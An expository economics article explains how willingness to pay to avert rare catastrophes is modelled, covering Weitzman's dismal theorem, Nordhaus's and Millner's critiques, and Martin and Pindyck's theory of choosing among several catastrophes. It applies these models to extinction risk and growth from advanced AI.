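# Willingness to pay to avert rare catastrophes, applied to advanced AI

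## What it means to price the avoidance of a catastrophe

Economists measure the harm of a possible catastrophe by asking how much people would give up to eliminate the risk. The method grew out of research on depressions, wars, pandemics and climate change, and several economists have recently applied it to advanced artificial intelligence. AI is an awkward case because the technology that might cause the disaster might also make everyone much richer. Jones (2023) argued in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI could raise living standards by more than electricity or the internet did, and that it may pose greater risks than nuclear weapons. Jones added that AI seems most likely to be dangerous in the same world in which it transforms the economy. If slowing AI down would reduce both economic growth and the chance of human extinction, economists can ask how much growth the lower risk is worth.

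Comparing growth with extinction risk requires a common unit, since growth is measured in percent per year and extinction risk is a probability. The models use consumption, the goods and services people enjoy in a year, and a rule for converting it into welfare.

### Willingness to pay and the cost of averting

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, define willingness to pay, w, as the largest fraction of consumption that society would sacrifice, now and forever, to achieve some goal. If w for a catastrophe is 5%, people would give up at most 5% of their consumption every year from now on to remove the risk.

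Willingness to pay, w, is the demand side of the problem. Martin and Pindyck treat the supply side, the cost of removing the risk, separately. They express that cost as a permanent tax on consumption at a rate τ, just high enough to pay for averting the catastrophe. If society faces only one catastrophe, it should avert it when w is greater than τ, but this rule no longer holds when it faces several at once. For AI, w depends on people's preferences and the size of the risk, while τ depends on engineering and policy, for instance on how much output a slowdown forfeits and how well it works. Even a very large w therefore doesn't justify a slowdown without an estimate of τ.

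A permanent tax also represents slower growth imperfectly. After fifty years, a 1% tax leaves people 1% poorer, whereas a growth rate one percentage point lower leaves them about 39% poorer. Martin and Pindyck considered measuring benefits as a sacrifice of growth but followed the convention of using the level of consumption. Anyone applying their numbers to AI has to convert between the two measures.

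### Turning consumption into welfare

Nearly all of these models use a constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility function. Utility from consumption c is c^(1−η)/(1−η), or log c when η equals 1. The parameter η, risk aversion, determines how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

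| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility at η = 1 | Utility at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1.39 | −0.25 |
| 8 | 2.08 | −0.125 |
| rising without limit | rises without limit | approaches 0 |

Only the differences between rows matter here, so the minus signs have no significance. At η = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 to utility. At η = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125, and infinitely many doublings would add only 1 in total. Utility therefore has a ceiling, as it does for any η above 1, and economists call such a function bounded above. Halving consumption at η = 2 also lowers utility by exactly 1, so a person with these preferences would be indifferent between refusing and accepting a coin toss that would either halve their consumption or make them infinitely rich.

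The choice of η matters a great deal for AI, whose promised benefit is a very large increase in consumption. Martin and Pindyck report that work in finance and macroeconomics puts η between 2 and 5, sometimes higher. Utility has a ceiling at those values, so even a "singularity" that delivered infinite consumption would raise it by only a finite amount, as Jones points out.

Time preference, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which the models discount future welfare. At a ρ of 1%, welfare fifty years from now counts for about 60% of welfare today; at 5% it counts for about 8%. A constant level of welfare that lasts forever is worth the same as 1/ρ years of that welfare undiscounted, which is 100 years at 1% and 20 years at 5%. Time preference differs from the interest rate used to discount money, which also reflects growth in wealth. Future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar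 will be worth less to them, and η accounts for this. In the simplest case with no uncertainty, the interest rate equals ρ plus η times the growth rate, so a ρ of 1%, an η of 2 and growth of 2% give an interest rate of 5%.

### Why large projects need a different method

Martin and Pindyck calculate w in an example with two periods, consumption of 1 in each, η of 2 and no discounting. A disaster is certain to halve consumption in the second period unless people avert it. If they don't, welfare is −1 in the first period and −2 in the second, or −3 in total. If they avert it by giving up a fraction w of consumption in both periods, total welfare is −2/(1−w). The two totals are equal when w is one third.

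An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would instead multiply the avoided loss, here half a unit of consumption, by a going price. But the disaster changes the price of consumption in terms of welfare, because an extra unit is worth four times as much when consumption has fallen by half. The loss is 0.5 at the normal price and 2 at the disaster price, while the true loss of utility is 1.

The difficulty doesn't arise for a bridge or a dam, because these projects are what economists call marginal, meaning that they don't change national consumption enough to move the price. Pindyck and Wang (2009), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, make the same point about the cost of capital. An analyst can take it as given when valuing a bridge, but removing the risk of catastrophe would change it. The only sound way to value a project that large is to compare welfare in the whole economy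 with and without it, and w is based on that comparison.

Martin and Pindyck also formalize this by writing welfare as a function of the resources that go into each of two projects and expanding it around zero. The first-order terms are the usual net benefits. The second-order terms contain the squares and products of the project sizes, which are negligible when the projects are tiny. When the projects are large, the products matter, so the value of one project depends on whether society also undertakes the other. Their theory of choosing which of several catastrophes to avert builds on this dependence. A decision about AI that could multiply consumption or end it is clearly far from marginal.

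Before Martin and Pindyck, economists studied large losses mainly to explain why stocks have earned far more than government bills. The gap seemed too large to be explained by the economy's ordinary ups and downs. Thomas Rietz suggested in 1988 that investors want compensation for a small chance of collapse. Barro (2006) revived the idea in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, finding 60 falls in GDP per person of between 15% and 64% across 35 countries, or a chance of about 1.7% per country per year. Pindyck and Wang instead inferred the odds from the behaviour of US stocks between 1947 and 2008. They used these to calculate the permanent consumption tax that society would accept for protection: about 7% to limit any single loss to 15% of the capital stock, and about 50% to remove sudden shocks altogether. The second figure includes protection from small shocks, which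 make up most of those in the model (one arrives about every 1.4 years and destroys about 4% of capital), so it is higher than the tax society would accept to avoid catastrophes alone. Both figures assume that investors judged the odds correctly and that the economy never recovers its losses. Pindyck and Wang acknowledge that recoveries would lower them.

### Putting a value on death

The wars Barro studied killed millions of people, but his measure includes only the lost output. Pricing the avoidance of extinction requires valuing the deaths themselves. Economists do this with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of death by one in 10,000, together they pay $10 million to save, on average, one life.

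Estimates of the value of a statistical life come largely from choices such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. Most fall between 3 and 10 times lifetime income or consumption, according to Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, though a study of American soldiers' decisions to re-enlist found only $3 million to $4 million. The usual round number for US policy is $10 million, which is now on the low side. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million. For the Department of Health and Human Services, Kearsley (2025), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025*, gives $13.6 million, with a range from $6.3 million to $20.7 million. The Environmental Protection Agency, however, is to stop putting a money value on health benefits when it sets air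 pollution limits, as reported by Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, multiplies the low figure, $10 million, by a 1% risk of death and gets $100,000 per person, which is still more than a year's US GDP per person of about $85,000. This is a single payment for protection over the rest of a life, perhaps forty years or more, so it is not directly comparable with w, which society pays every year. Jones also divides $10 million by yearly consumption per person, about $56,000, to get v, the value of life in years of consumption, which is about 180. A 1% risk is then worth 1.8 years of consumption. With the Transportation Department's 2023 figure of $13.2 million, v would be about 236.

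The value of a statistical life describes small changes in small risks, so applying it to larger ones calls for caution. Martin and Pindyck expect people to pay much more than it implies to escape certain or highly probable death. Multiplying it across a whole population also gives an impossible total. Ten million dollars for every American comes to well over a century of US GDP at its present level, which nobody could pay.

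Fitting death into the utility function is a separate problem. When η is above 1, CRRA utility goes to minus infinity as consumption goes to zero. If death meant zero consumption, it would be infinitely bad, and people would give up almost everything they had to remove the slightest chance of it. People do not behave this way. If death meant zero utility, it would be better than any life, since CRRA utility is always negative when η is above 1.

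The usual fix is to keep death at zero and add a positive constant b, so that utility becomes b + c^(1−η)/(1−η). Robert Hall and Charles Jones, for example, did this in a 2007 study of health care spending. The value of life determines b. In the 2023 paper, Jones spreads $10 million over forty remaining years, which gives $250,000 a year, or about 6 times consumption per person of roughly $40,000. (The later figure of 180 for v implies only 4.5 a year, mainly because it uses the higher consumption figure.) If η = 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, a year of life yields utility of b − 1 and an extra unit of consumption is worth 1, so a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption when b is 7.

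That calibration limits how much risk AI-driven growth can justify. Utility today is 6 and cannot exceed 7, so growth can make a year of life at most a sixth better than it is now. At η = 1, the same procedure gives b = 6 and utility has no ceiling, so enough growth could compensate for any risk short of certain extinction.

The fit is open to doubt. At η = 2 and b = 7, a 10% rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life by about 23%. The rise would be only 10% under Kearsley's assumption that the value of life grows in proportion to income, and just 5% or 6% under the estimates that Martin and Pindyck cite in the 2019 paper. Taken at face value, those estimates imply an η below 1 and so no ceiling, which contradicts the evidence from finance. Martin and Pindyck note the conflict but don't resolve it.

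The formula is also unreliable at low consumption. With the same numbers, utility falls to zero at one seventh of average US consumption, which implies that anyone poorer would be better off dead. Jones puts US living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries, so the formula cannot be a serious description of how people there value their lives. It is fitted only to the average American and deserves less trust the further consumption moves from that level. The constant gives death a finite price, but utility still goes to minus infinity as survivors' consumption approaches zero. If such collapses are not rare enough, the expected loss is unlimited, as in Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem.

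## Weitzman's dismal theorem: when expected losses have no limit

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) worked out conditions under which the possibility of a collapse in consumption outweighs everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. His main example was global warming, but the argument is more general. People have to estimate how widely future outcomes might vary, and they cannot determine from any finite amount of data how likely the very worst ones are.

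### From an unknown spread to a fat tail

The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, net of climate damage, and utility is CRRA. Weitzman asks how much consumption people would give up today to have one more unit for certain in the future. Leaving time preference aside, this amount is the average of C^(−η), the marginal utility of future consumption.

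If the logarithm of C is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the price is exp(−ημ + η²s²/2). This is finite for every s but rises steeply as s grows. When η is 2 and μ is 0, the price is about 7 for s = 1, about 3,000 for s = 2 and about 80 trillion for s = 4.

Economists usually put a single estimate of s into this formula. Weitzman instead assumed that people don't know s and infer it from n observations, which loosely represent the findings of n scientific studies. Their prior, meaning their beliefs before they see the data, is proportional to s^(−k), a form that doesn't depend on the units of measurement. A larger k means stronger prior knowledge that s is not large. After n observations, the probability density of s still falls only as s^(−(n+k)) when s is large.

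People who are unsure of s should average the price over all possible values of s, and that average is infinite because, as s grows, the price eventually rises faster than the density falls. Moving from an s of 2 to an s of 4 raises the price by a factor of 26 billion, while it cuts the density by a factor of about a thousand if n + k is 10 and about a billion if n + k is 30. The gap widens at still larger values of s, and more data only raise the value of s at which the price begins to outpace the fall in density.

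The same result follows from the distribution of future consumption. Averaging normal distributions over the uncertain s produces a Student-t distribution for log C, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails. Weitzman calls a tail fat if its probability shrinks more slowly than exponentially. The Student-t density shrinks only as a power of the distance from the centre, while marginal utility grows exponentially as log C falls. Exponential growth eventually outgrows any power, and John Geweke showed in 2001 that this combination gives infinite expected values. Weitzman extended the result to almost any starting distribution, including ones that would rule out unlimited losses if s were known.

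### The floor on consumption

Nobody can use an infinite price, so Weitzman put a floor, D, under consumption. It represents a starvation level below which people die, and death has a utility of zero. The height of the floor depends on the value of life:

D = [1 + (η−1)v]^(−1/(η−1))

Here v is the value of life in years of consumption. Weitzman calls it λ and means something broader, closer to the value of civilization or of life on Earth, per person. At η = 2 the formula reduces to 1/(1+v), so the floor is about 1% of today's consumption if v is 100 and 0.1% if v is 1,000. In Jones's calibration, utility reached zero at one seventh of average consumption. The figures differ mainly because Jones spread the value of a life over forty years, whereas Weitzman sets all of it against a single period's consumption.

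With the floor in place, marginal utility cannot exceed D^(−η), so today's price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is finite. At η = 2 and v = 100, it is at most about 10,000. The dismal theorem is that, for any fixed n and k, this price goes to infinity as v does. The price has no limit only because v can be arbitrarily large. If v is fixed, the price converges to its true value as data accumulate. But for any amount of data, some larger v would still let the tail dominate the price.

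### A thin tail and a fat tail compared

Data on ordinary outcomes do little to distinguish a fat tail from a thin one. In his lecture *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted a normal distribution and a Pareto distribution, whose tail declines as a power law, to the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. But the chance of more than 10°C is 1.4% under the Pareto distribution, 20,000 times the 0.00007% under the normal one.

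Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, calculated how such a difference affects welfare. In the example, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1+T) of its original level, so 10°C destroys 91% of it. Pindyck compared a thin-tailed exponential distribution with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution, chosen so that each gives roughly a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. At η = 2, the expected marginal utility of consumption is 13 with the thin tail and infinite with the fat one. Adding Weitzman's floor to Pindyck's example gives the following results.

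| Value of life (v) | Floor on consumption | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11% | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 13.0 | 1,391 |
| no limit | none | 13.0 | infinite |

With the thin tail, v stops mattering once it is reasonably large, so choosing 100 or 10,000 makes no practical difference. With the fat tail, every tenfold increase in v raises the answer almost fivefold. Choosing a v is an easy way to avoid the infinity, but that choice then largely determines the result.

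### What Weitzman concluded

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) wrote that society's real willingness to pay to prevent climate change is below 100% of output, and that the infinite expected loss is a formal way of showing how much the tail can matter. He was criticizing the precision that economists claimed for their climate models. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, economists ignore outcomes rarer than some cutoff because they assume that including them would barely change the answer, but they can't assume this when the tail is fat.

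Weitzman therefore put the burden of proof on analysts who leave the tail out, and wanted them to simulate losses of 99% of consumption or more before cutting it off. Weitzman also favoured more caution about emissions, more research into how fat the tail is, and serious study of emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, but admitted to not knowing how much more caution was right. Weitzman used 22 published studies and an allowance for extra feedbacks to estimate about a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and about a 1% chance that it would do so by more than 20°C, but called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

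Weitzman also claimed that this kind of uncertainty could matter more than the discount rate, which was then the main dispute in climate economics. Dietz (2011) tested this in *High Impact, Low Probability* by putting fat-tailed distributions into a climate-economy model. The welfare estimates depended strongly on the tails, but time preference could still matter under plausible assumptions.

### How fat the tail has to be

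William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, responded almost at once in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted that the choice of distribution is important but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he set out two conditions: marginal utility has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of very low consumption has to fall slowly enough for this to matter.

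A fat tail alone is not enough to make expected marginal utility infinite. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below some small level c shrinks in proportion to c^a. Expected marginal utility is then finite as long as η is less than a. (Martin and Pindyck's model of several catastrophes requires a similar limit on the fatness of the tail.) Weitzman gets an infinite value for every positive η because his fat tail applies to the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total collapses far more likely than a power law in consumption itself would.

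To measure how fat the tail is, Nordhaus collected data on falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Nordhaus estimated a at about 4.2 for all the large falls and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%, and concluded that the tail is not fat enough for the theorem to apply. The estimates are less reassuring than that, because estimates of η from finance run from 2 to 5, and at η = 3 expected marginal utility is finite if a is 4.2 but infinite if a is 2.4. National collapses are also a doubtful guide to a worldwide one, since a single ruined country can trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them.

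Nordhaus also used ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Weitzman answered that a limit on warming does not limit losses, because nobody knows how much damage such temperatures would do.

The prior can also be questioned. Millner (2013) pointed out in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* that another standard method of representing ignorance gives a prior that falls exponentially in s rather than as a power of s. But the price is still infinite in the normal example, because exp(η²s²/2) grows faster than any exponential shrinks. The price becomes finite only if the prior falls about as fast as a narrow bell curve or rules out large values of s entirely. People would need a good reason to be that confident, and Weitzman thought they had none for climate change.

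### How bad zero consumption is

Nordhaus's other condition is easier to dispute, because societies, like individuals, don't treat death as infinitely bad. Nordhaus observed that under CRRA utility with η above 1, governments should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

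Pindyck agreed that marginal utility should become very large near zero consumption, perhaps some multiple of the value of a statistical life, but not infinite. If marginal utility has a limit, a fat tail need not imply a greater willingness to pay than a thin one. In the table's first row, for example, the thin-tailed distribution gives a 36% chance of more than 2°C of warming and the fat-tailed one only 23%. If marginal utility stops rising at a consumption level of 11%, these moderate losses outweigh the extreme ones.

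Weitzman anticipated this objection, and the floor on consumption itself limits marginal utility. He replied that analysts can remove the infinity in many ways, but each leaves a large number that depends on the details of the method. This is right for the larger values of v in the table, though not for every reasonable utility function. Millner tried one in which relative risk aversion falls to zero as consumption falls to zero. The price of future consumption changed by a factor of about 100 million as one parameter rose from 0.001 to 1, then hardly changed as the parameter rose further. People who accept the higher values of that parameter get a moderate and stable answer even with a very fat tail. Millner concluded that the question the theorem raises is an ethical one about how bad society considers the worst outcomes to be.

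Millner found the asteroid example less convincing. A few officials decide what to spend on asteroid defence, and they may not include the most cautious members of society. In one of Millner's examples, each person's utility has a lower limit, but the sum of their utilities has none because a tiny, extremely risk-averse minority dominates it. Low spending on asteroid defence is therefore weak evidence about what society as a whole should pay.

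Weitzman also argued that a policy maker who thinks a fat tail and a thin one are equally likely should lean towards the policy that suits the fat tail, because wrongly assuming a thin tail is the more harmful mistake. Similarly, a homeowner whose two equally credible advisers disagree about fire insurance would lean towards buying it. The argument is persuasive, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on protection.

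### What an infinite price means for policy

An infinite price for the first unit of future consumption doesn't imply that people should give up everything. Suppose there is a 1% chance that future consumption will be zero and a 99% chance that it will equal today's, with η at 2 and no discounting. The first unit people set aside is infinitely valuable, since it might be all they have. The value of each further unit drops quickly, and the best amount to store is only about 13% of current consumption. Several economists, including Larry Karp, made this objection to the theorem.

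Millner replied that the objection assumes a perfectly safe way of moving consumption into the future, and cutting emissions is not one. Expected welfare can diverge at every level of spending if the worst outcomes remain possible whatever people do. Millner found that this happens whenever η is above 1.5, under the common assumption that damages grow with the square of temperature and a plausible fat tail for warming.

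Even if expected losses were infinite at every level of spending, this would not be enough to decide what to do. As Nordhaus noted, the theorem contains no policies. A decision depends on how much a policy changes the probability of the worst outcomes, and Weitzman's model has no variable for this. For example, if nothing can stop the largest asteroids, the harm they would do is no reason to spend more on deflecting smaller ones.

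The model also keeps the number of people fixed while their consumption falls towards zero, which Millner called "manifestly absurd". Millner's alternative multiplies the number of people by how far their average utility exceeds a critical level, at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. As consumption collapses, people die, so fewer are left to suffer its extreme effects. If the population shrinks in proportion to c^θ, a θ greater than η − 1 is enough to keep the total finite, and the total is zero when nobody is left.

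### Does the theorem apply to extinction from AI?

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible catastrophes that might deserve the same treatment as climate change, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement". Neither developed the idea, so applying the theorem to AI means extending their models.

The extension largely fails for extinction, because Weitzman's infinite expected loss comes from survivors whose consumption approaches zero, and extinction leaves no survivors. Each person loses a life worth v years of consumption, so if the probability of extinction is p, the expected loss per person is p times v. This is how Jones arrived at 1.8 years of consumption for a 1% risk. The expected loss is finite as long as the value of life is finite.

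One of Weitzman's examples has this form. With v at 1,000, η at 2 and a 0.5% chance (p) of a catastrophe that ends all life, people would give up about 83% of their consumption for one period to avoid it. At η = 2, the general formula for this share is w = pv/(1+pv), which doesn't involve a fat tail. The share is large because pv is 5. With v at 100, it would be one third.

Uncertainty about p doesn't create a fat tail either, because p can't exceed 1 and the expected loss rises only in proportion to it. Someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% can use the average, 5.05%, and get exactly the right expected loss. Using the average doesn't work for Weitzman's s, because the price rises so steeply with s that the average price depends mostly on the largest values of s.

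A higher chance of extinction would even lower the price in the dismal theorem, which is what people should pay today for a unit of consumption stored for the future. That unit is worthless if nobody is alive to use it, so extinction risk acts like a higher rate of time preference. Anyone who used this price to measure the danger from AI would therefore find that the future counts for less as the danger grows.

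Weitzman's warning about fragile answers does carry over to extinction. With a thin tail, v eventually stops mattering because the worst outcomes are so rare. But extinction is a single event whose probability doesn't depend on v, so doubling v always doubles the expected loss. The value of v is also disputed. Jones's figure of 180 leaves out future generations, and counting their lives could make it far larger, especially if ρ is low.

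Data do little to settle p. Suppose an analyst treats each year as an independent test of whether AI causes extinction, and ten years pass safely. With a uniform prior, the estimated risk for the next year is 1 in 12. With another standard prior that is also meant to represent ignorance, it is 1 in 22. The safe years are even less informative than this calculation assumes, because years with weaker AI systems reveal little about stronger ones. Weitzman considered asteroids less worrying than climate change because astronomers know a lot about orbits and past collisions, but there is no comparable record for AI.

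The expected loss is limited only if extinction is the worst that can happen. An AI catastrophe that left survivors in extreme poverty would bring back the original problem, unless the analyst set a lower limit on their utility. Some futures might also be worse than extinction. Under Millner's alternative, a large population living below the critical level has a negative total, while an empty world has a total of zero.

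AI could also make expected gains infinite. If η is below 1, expected utility is infinite when the logarithm of future consumption has a fat upper tail, for the same mathematical reason as in Weitzman's model. At η = 1, expected utility is infinite only if the tail is so fat that the logarithm of consumption has no finite average, or if there is some chance of infinite consumption. Growiec and Prettner's model of AI and growth can also produce infinite welfare. An infinite expected gain would justify accepting any extinction risk short of certainty, which is no more credible than paying everything to avoid a tiny risk. An η above 1 rules out infinite gains, but losses remain unlimited as consumption approaches zero.

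## Martin and Pindyck: choosing among several catastrophes

Weitzman analysed one catastrophe at a time, but a government deciding how much to spend on climate policy also has to think about pandemics, terrorism and other disasters. In their 2015 paper, Martin and Pindyck show that even if averting each catastrophe seems worth the cost when considered on its own, society may do better by not averting some of them.

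### Two catastrophes in two periods

In the earlier two-period example, w was 33% for a disaster certain to halve consumption in the second period. Martin and Pindyck add a second disaster of the same kind. If people avert neither, second-period consumption falls to a quarter, and total welfare at η = 2 is −1 − 4 = −5. If they avert one by giving up a fraction w of consumption, welfare is −3/(1−w), which equals −5 when w is 40%. If they avert both, welfare is −2/(1−w), which equals −5 when w is 60%.

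The second disaster is a background risk for the first, and it raises w from 33% to 40%. People whose consumption has already halved lose less in absolute terms when it halves again, but each unit they lose matters more to them. The greater value of each unit outweighs the smaller loss whenever η is above 1.

The two values of w sum to 80%, but people would pay only 60% to avert both disasters, because the first sacrifice leaves them poorer and makes the next one more painful.

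Now suppose that averting each disaster costs 35% of consumption.

| Disasters averted | Welfare before costs | Welfare after costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −5 |
| One | −3 | −4.62 |
| Both | −2 | −4.73 |

Averting exactly one disaster is best, even though w is 40% for each and the cost is only 35%. Once people have averted the first, the second is the only one left, so they would again pay only 33% of their remaining consumption to avert it, which is less than the cost. The values of w give the same answer, because going from 40% to 60% takes 20 of the 60 points people still have, or a third.

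At this price, neither disaster would be worth averting if it were the only one, but people who face both will pay to avert one of them.

### The full model

In the full model, consumption starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate g. Catastrophes of type i strike at random, λ_i times a year on average, and each one permanently cuts consumption to a random fraction z_i of its previous level. Growth then continues at the same rate from the lower level. The types are independent, and each can strike repeatedly.

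With CRRA utility, expected welfare is

welfare = 1 / [(1−η)R], where R = ρ + (η−1)g − ΣL_i

L_i = λ_i × (average of z_i^(1−η) − 1)

Without catastrophes, R would simply be the rate at which the model discounts future utility, taking account of both time preference and growth. Each type of catastrophe reduces R by L_i, which is larger when the catastrophe strikes more often or destroys more. Welfare is negative when η is above 1, so a larger R means higher welfare. Averting catastrophe i adds L_i back to R, while giving up a fraction w of consumption multiplies welfare by (1−w)^(1−η). Setting welfare with and without the catastrophe equal gives

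w_i = 1 − [R/(R + L_i)]^(1/(η−1))

For example, let η be 2, and let ρ and g both be 2%, so that R would be 4% in a world without catastrophes. A catastrophe that halves consumption and strikes once a century on average has an L of 1%. It reduces R to 3%, and people would pay 1 − 3/4, or 25% of consumption forever, to eliminate it. With two such types of catastrophe, R is 2%, and people would pay 33% to eliminate either one and 50% to eliminate both.

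Four such types would reduce R to zero, and expected welfare would be minus infinity. No single catastrophe does more than halve consumption, but repeated halvings would be frequent enough to outweigh growth and discounting. The formulas for w apply only when R is positive.

### Benefits add, costs multiply

Percentages of consumption are awkward to combine, so Martin and Pindyck convert w and τ into percentage changes in utility:

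B_i = (1−w_i)^(1−η) − 1

K_i = (1−τ_i)^(1−η) − 1

B measures the benefit of averting a catastrophe and K measures the cost, and B exceeds K exactly when w exceeds τ. In the model, B_i equals L_i/R. Because R is the same for every catastrophe, the benefit of averting a group of them is the sum of their separate B values. This is the paper's Result 1, and it implies that w for the group is always less than the sum of the separate w values. In the example with two types, each B is 0.5, so B for averting both is 1, which corresponds to a w of 50%.

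Costs combine differently, because each new tax applies to what the earlier ones have left. Two taxes of 20% leave people with 64% of their consumption. Result 2 combines the two rules. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one that maximizes

(1 + ΣB) / Π(1 + K)

where the sum and the product run over the catastrophes in the set, and the value for averting nothing is 1. Martin and Pindyck could have added the tax rates instead of multiplying what remains after each tax. That would make large groups even more expensive, so their choice favours averting many catastrophes.

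When there are few catastrophes and all their values of B and K are small, this comes close to the ordinary rule of averting whatever has a B above its K. With many catastrophes, the two can differ even if each catastrophe is small. Suppose society faces a large number of identical catastrophes, each with a w of 2% and a τ of 1.5%. At η = 2, it should avert 17 of them and then stop, at which point the taxes take about 23% of consumption. It should stop at 9 if η is 3 and at 6 if η is 4.

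Small catastrophes can also crowd out a large one. If η is 4 and there are dozens of catastrophes with a w of 1% and a τ of 0.5%, a large one with a τ of 5% is worth averting only if its w is above about 8.7%.

### The hurdle for a second catastrophe

Suppose society is certain to avert catastrophe 1. It should then avert catastrophe 2 as well only if

B_2/K_2 > 1 + B_1

A benefit greater than the cost is no longer enough to justify averting a second catastrophe, and the benefit required rises with the benefit of averting the first. In one of the paper's cases, η is 3, willingness to pay (w) is 60% for the first catastrophe and 20% for the second, and the second costs 10% to avert. The benefit of averting the first, B_1, is 5.25, so averting the second must have a benefit at least 6.25 times its cost. The benefit is only 2.4 times the cost, so society should not avert the second catastrophe.

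This hurdle is the ordinary test of w against τ, applied to a world in which catastrophe 1 no longer exists. Averting catastrophe 1 raises R by L_1, which reduces the benefit of averting catastrophe 2 from B_2 to B_2/(1 + B_1). Averting catastrophe 2 is then worthwhile only if this smaller benefit exceeds K_2. In the example, people would pay 20% to avert catastrophe 2 while catastrophe 1 still threatens them, but only about 4% once it is gone. The simple rule fails because it still uses the 20% figure after catastrophe 1 has been averted.

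Two shortcuts follow when η is above 1. A catastrophe's w is highest when all the others are still in the background, so one that fails the ordinary test then is never worth averting. Martin and Pindyck call this rule "Do No Harm" (Result 3). A catastrophe's w is lowest when no others exist, so one that passes the test even then is worth averting whatever society does about the rest. The difficult cases lie in between, like the two disasters that each cost 35% to avert, where w was 33% for each alone and 40% with the other in the background.

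### Why choosing one at a time can fail

Martin and Pindyck show that, in the difficult cases, averting the most worthwhile catastrophe first and then looking for the next can lead to the wrong set. In their example, η is 2. Catastrophe A has a w of 50% and costs a third of consumption to avert, while B and C each have a w of 37.5% and cost 20%. The last column below gives the value of the objective. At η = 2, a value of 1.33 is as good as having a third more consumption and no protection.

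| Catastrophes averted | Consumption given up | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.00 |
| B only | 20% | 1.28 |
| A only | 33% | 1.33 |
| A and B | 47% | 1.39 |
| A, B and C | 57% | 1.37 |
| B and C | 36% | 1.41 |

Someone who chose one catastrophe at a time would avert A, then B, and then stop, because averting C as well would make things worse. The best choice is to avert B and C but not A. Averting B and C together costs only slightly more than averting A alone and has a greater benefit.

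In general, the only sure way to find the best set of catastrophes to avert is to compare all 2^N possible sets, where N is the number of catastrophes. Result 4 narrows the search a little. If any catastrophe has a w above its τ, society should avert at least one, though not necessarily that one. If one catastrophe has both the highest w and the lowest τ, and passes the ordinary test, it belongs in the best set. If η is high enough, with w and τ held fixed, society should avert exactly one catastrophe, the one with the largest ratio of (1−τ) to (1−w).

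Between these cases, the answer can change erratically. Martin and Pindyck drew random values of w and τ for eight catastrophes and varied η. At η = 5, society should avert only the one they call "doomsday". At η = 4, it should avert two others instead, and at η = 3, it should avert three, still not including doomsday. At lower values of η, it should again avert doomsday.

### When the simple rule works

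With log utility (η = 1), society can judge each catastrophe separately and should avert every one whose w exceeds its τ (Result 5). This is because the two effects of background risk cancel exactly. If people's consumption halves, a later loss of a given percentage takes half as many units from them, but each unit is worth twice as much to them.

In the two-period example with log utility, people would pay 29% to avert one disaster, whether or not they also faced the other, and 50% to avert both. After paying 29% to avert the first, they would pay 29% of what remained to avert the second, so averting one disaster does not change the case for averting the other.

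The simple rule is also a good approximation when η is only slightly above 1. But estimates of η from finance range from 2 to 5, and the interdependence is strong at those values. An economist who uses log utility for convenience therefore also assumes that catastrophes can be valued separately.

### Reducing a risk without removing it

Removing a risk completely is often impossible, so Martin and Pindyck also value policies that only make a catastrophe less frequent. They treat one type of catastrophe as two independent types, one that the policy prevents and one that it doesn't. Inspecting shipping containers, for instance, might stop some fraction of nuclear terrorist attacks. If a policy removes a fraction q of the risk, its benefit is q times B, and

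w(q) = 1 − [1 + qB]^(−1/(η−1))

According to Result 6, halving a risk brings half the utility benefit of removing it, but people would pay more than half as much for it (w(½) > w/2). In the paper's numerical example with η = 4, people would pay 30.9% of consumption to eliminate the risk of a very deadly pandemic, and the formula implies they would pay 20.8% to halve it. The remaining half is a background risk, which makes removing the first half more valuable.

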